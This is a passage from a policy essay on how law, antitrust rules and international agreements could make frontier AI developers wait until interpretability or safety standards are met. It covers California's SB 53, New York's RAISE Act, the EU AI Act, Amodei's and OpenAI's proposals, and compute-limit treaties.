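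Even a waiver would offer only partial protection, because agency guidance limits only what the agencies themselves will prosecute. Courts hearing private lawsuits can treat it as persuasive but do not have to follow it. News broke on 21 September that customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The four plaintiffs subscribe to the companies' chatbots and want to represent other subscribers. They claim that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, and that the coordination began with the July letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

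The letter is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because employees signed it and asked the government to act. The companies didn't seem to act like a cartel in the autumn either, since Anthropic released a new model two days into OpenAI's September pause. But a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses, and defending a case takes years, so even a weak claim gives companies a reason to avoid reciprocal promises.

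The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown for safety was ordinary cooperation or needed special protection.

A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for legislation. For a wait of several months or more, antitrust risk is therefore a strong reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

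### Laws that hold a company to its own words

No law in force in California or the European Union requires a developer to wait until interpretability reaches a given standard, and neither does New York's new act. The closest they come is requiring companies to follow safety policies that the companies write themselves.

| Law | Who is covered | Who judges compliance | Maximum penalty | Can foreign rivals ignore it? |
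|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Largely, if they have no business in California |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Largely, if they have no business in New York |
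| EU AI Act, enforceable against large general models since August 2026 | Companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only by staying out of the EU market |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a company put the invented clause into that framework and then started a larger run without passing the test, California's attorney general could sue. The law would make a unilateral condition more credible without binding any rival to it.

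However, the company can amend its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can also leave the promise out of that framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy, so a promise that appears only in the RSP does not obviously fall under the duty to comply.

The penalty is also far too small to outweigh the gain from a new flagship model. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes.

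SB 53 could even discourage strong promises. A company that knows the state may sue it for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules it can easily keep, and an interpretability condition is the kind of rule its lawyers would remove.

The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed its tools had passed a test they had failed would therefore take a legal risk as well as a reputational one.

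New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator could conceivably have used such a ban to demand evidence from a model's internals. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated follows California's approach and requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

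The European rules are stronger. Providers of the most capable general models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand changes to a model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would cost Anthropic about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate, or 11 days' revenue. A year's delay would probably still cost more, but losing the European market would be serious.

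Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which they continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and submits them to the Commission. If a developer included an interpretability standard, the Commission would therefore monitor whether the developer applied it. The Commission could in principle press for such a standard, but it would have to explain why the evidence from ordinary testing was not enough. European law mainly applies to models sold in Europe, so a developer could keep a more capable model for internal research with much less interference.

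In 2025, Amodei suggested requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see who was behaving responsibly. California later enacted roughly what he suggested. By June 2026, his company, Anthropic, was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was accelerating too fast for transparency alone to be enough and that governments had to do more.

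### The five principles

In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated research, which went beyond an executive order from Trump, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles deal with speed, and an interpretability condition would fit most naturally there.

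One possible rule is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project expects a 60-to-90-day rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate is very uncertain, and it generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

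A waiting period would give interpretability researchers more time with each new model, but it would end on a fixed date whether or not they had learned anything. To turn it into an interpretability condition, the agency would have to use its power to extend the period until the developer's tools met a standard.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises two forms that Amodei's last principle, pacing the frontier, could take. The law could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. It could instead prohibit them from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the second form and would have an agency set the thresholds.

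Of the proposals, this comes closest to a legal interpretability condition. The agency could require the developer of a model above some capability level to show from the model's internals that the model has no hidden aims. Amodei lists developers' ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. But he does not appear to have proposed interpretability as the legal test, and a developer could presumably offer other evidence.

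Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He supports the testing and evaluator requirements and agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing risk is so immature. Deciding whether a model passes an interpretability test would be among the most contestable. A limit on computing power would let an agency slow all developers down without judging how good interpretability tools are, and researchers could use the time to improve them.

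### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. The first threshold's requirement would focus on "monitorability", because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

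This is close to an interpretability condition for the whole industry, because a developer would have to stop at a stated point until people could see what its models were doing. But monitoring a model is easier than understanding it. A model could pass because activation classifiers like OpenAI's monitor it, or because people can read the reasoning it writes before answering, even if researchers still couldn't explain how it worked. OpenAI also wants the standards to accommodate different technical approaches, so they are unlikely to require any one kind of tool.

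OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower being better. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress.

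One drawback of perplexity as a legal limit is that it depends on the text in the test and on how a model divides that text into pieces. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. RL can also make a model much better at coding or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which these problems make necessary.

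The proposal is vaguer about enforcement than about measurement. OpenAI does not describe what the government should do or what should happen to a company that ignores the limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by an international body that could inspect developers and require audits. Altman now describes the limits as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until someone supplies those details, the proposal gives a careful company no added protection from a careless rival.

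### Who would write the rules, and for whom

The most common objection to these approaches is regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Ferguson's remark about suspicious requests was a version of this objection. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that a few companies with common commercial interests should not write the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using the antitrust exemption as a pretext for a cartel.

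In Clubic's report, Bergmayer replies that companies sometimes seek regulation to hold others back and sometimes because they are genuinely cautious. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, unlike this very public debate. But at least some of the lobbying was private. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

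An interpretability mandate would be unusually open to this objection, because a test designed around Anthropic's tools would hurt Anthropic much less than its competitors. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rule only to the most capable models, having an independent body write the test, and requiring companies to publish any method that others need to pass it.

People also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In June, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law that met a minimum standard. In November, according to Lotz, Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Developers usually complain that different state rules are expensive to follow. For an interpretability condition, the states matter mostly as a fallback. If Congress enacted a weak rule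 and overrode the rest, California could no longer hold a company to a stronger promise the company had made, and measures other states have passed, such as Illinois' SB 315, might lose their force too.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. He is probably right about the largest risks, since a company cannot compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys it. Liability might still encourage companies to use interpretability in ordinary cases. If inspecting a model's internals became normal practice, a developer that skipped the inspection and missed a detectable fault would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care.

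The hardest objection to an interpretability condition is one Amodei himself raised in 2025, that nobody could yet specify what the law should require. The auditing experiments published since then mostly support him. A regulator who set a high pass mark today would halt scaling for an unknown length of time, while a low pass mark would mean certifying models on weak evidence.

A law could avoid that choice for now by requiring developers to take a test but not to pass it. Every frontier developer would submit to the same blind audit, run by an outside body, and publish the result. Developers would not have to wait, but the results would show whether interpretability tools were improving, which nobody can currently measure. If they were, a legislature could add a pass mark later.

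### An agreement that includes China

A federal law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Amodei would address this by combining export controls with negotiation. He applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but does not limit training. Mowshowitz accepts that America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a fair reply to people who reject every domestic rule because of China, but it justifies waiting only months.

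Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. A demanding interpretability condition supports Lifland's case, because by Amodei's own estimate a full scan is at least three years away, which is longer than any American lead.

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed several ways for the government to pace domestic AI development, and thought that broadly similar rules could work internationally. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would require them to use, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish their work from the safety share, with a few exceptions, so that they gained nothing by disguising capability research as safety. This rule could support far more interpretability research than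 developers do now, and every competitor would get the published results.

The group also proposed capping the risk each company may create at something like 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In August it considered this the best regime in theory, because it rewards a company for becoming safer and not just for being slow. But the assessors would need to be competent and able to resist pressure from the companies, and a government could use their subjective judgements against a company it disliked. By December, Lifland was pointing readers to a post arguing that this was not currently the right way to set the pace. An interpretability pass mark would share most of these weaknesses.

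Inspectors would need better instruments to verify an agreement between countries. The AI Futures Project suggests putting monitoring devices on data-centre networks and modifying chips so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. Both governments would also have to find "dark compute", meaning chips that neither has declared. The group estimates that an agreement could provide years and perhaps decades of extra time, compared with at most about a year for a domestic rule that China does not match.

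*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and Lifland names it as one of the deals worth negotiating. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is 1% of the threshold in California's law. Members would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and register clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. The ban would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

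This has the same form as the invented clause, but it applies to everyone and replaces the interpretability test with a broader safety standard. It would close nearly all the gaps in the weaker arrangements, since foreign rivals could not ignore it and a company could not rewrite it. The enormous drawback is that it would stop almost all frontier work. Its drafters admit that the political will for it does not exist.

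China would also have to want an agreement. Amodei's September plan called for slowing China's progress as well as for safety. The state newspaper *China Daily*, quoted by Tom's Hardware, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint is self-interested but reasonable, because Beijing has little reason to accept limits from a country trying to widen its lead. The assurance game suggests that each side has to believe the other would prefer to wait. Export controls make that harder to believe, even if they also give American developers time.

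Both international plans mainly limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips, operations and the share of computing power spent on training. To enforce an interpretability standard across borders, Chinese and American inspectors would have to study the internals of each other's most capable models, which both countries' developers would want to protect from theft. The two governments could more easily agree to stop at a fixed amount of computing power and wait to settle how good interpretability must be until they decide whether to resume.
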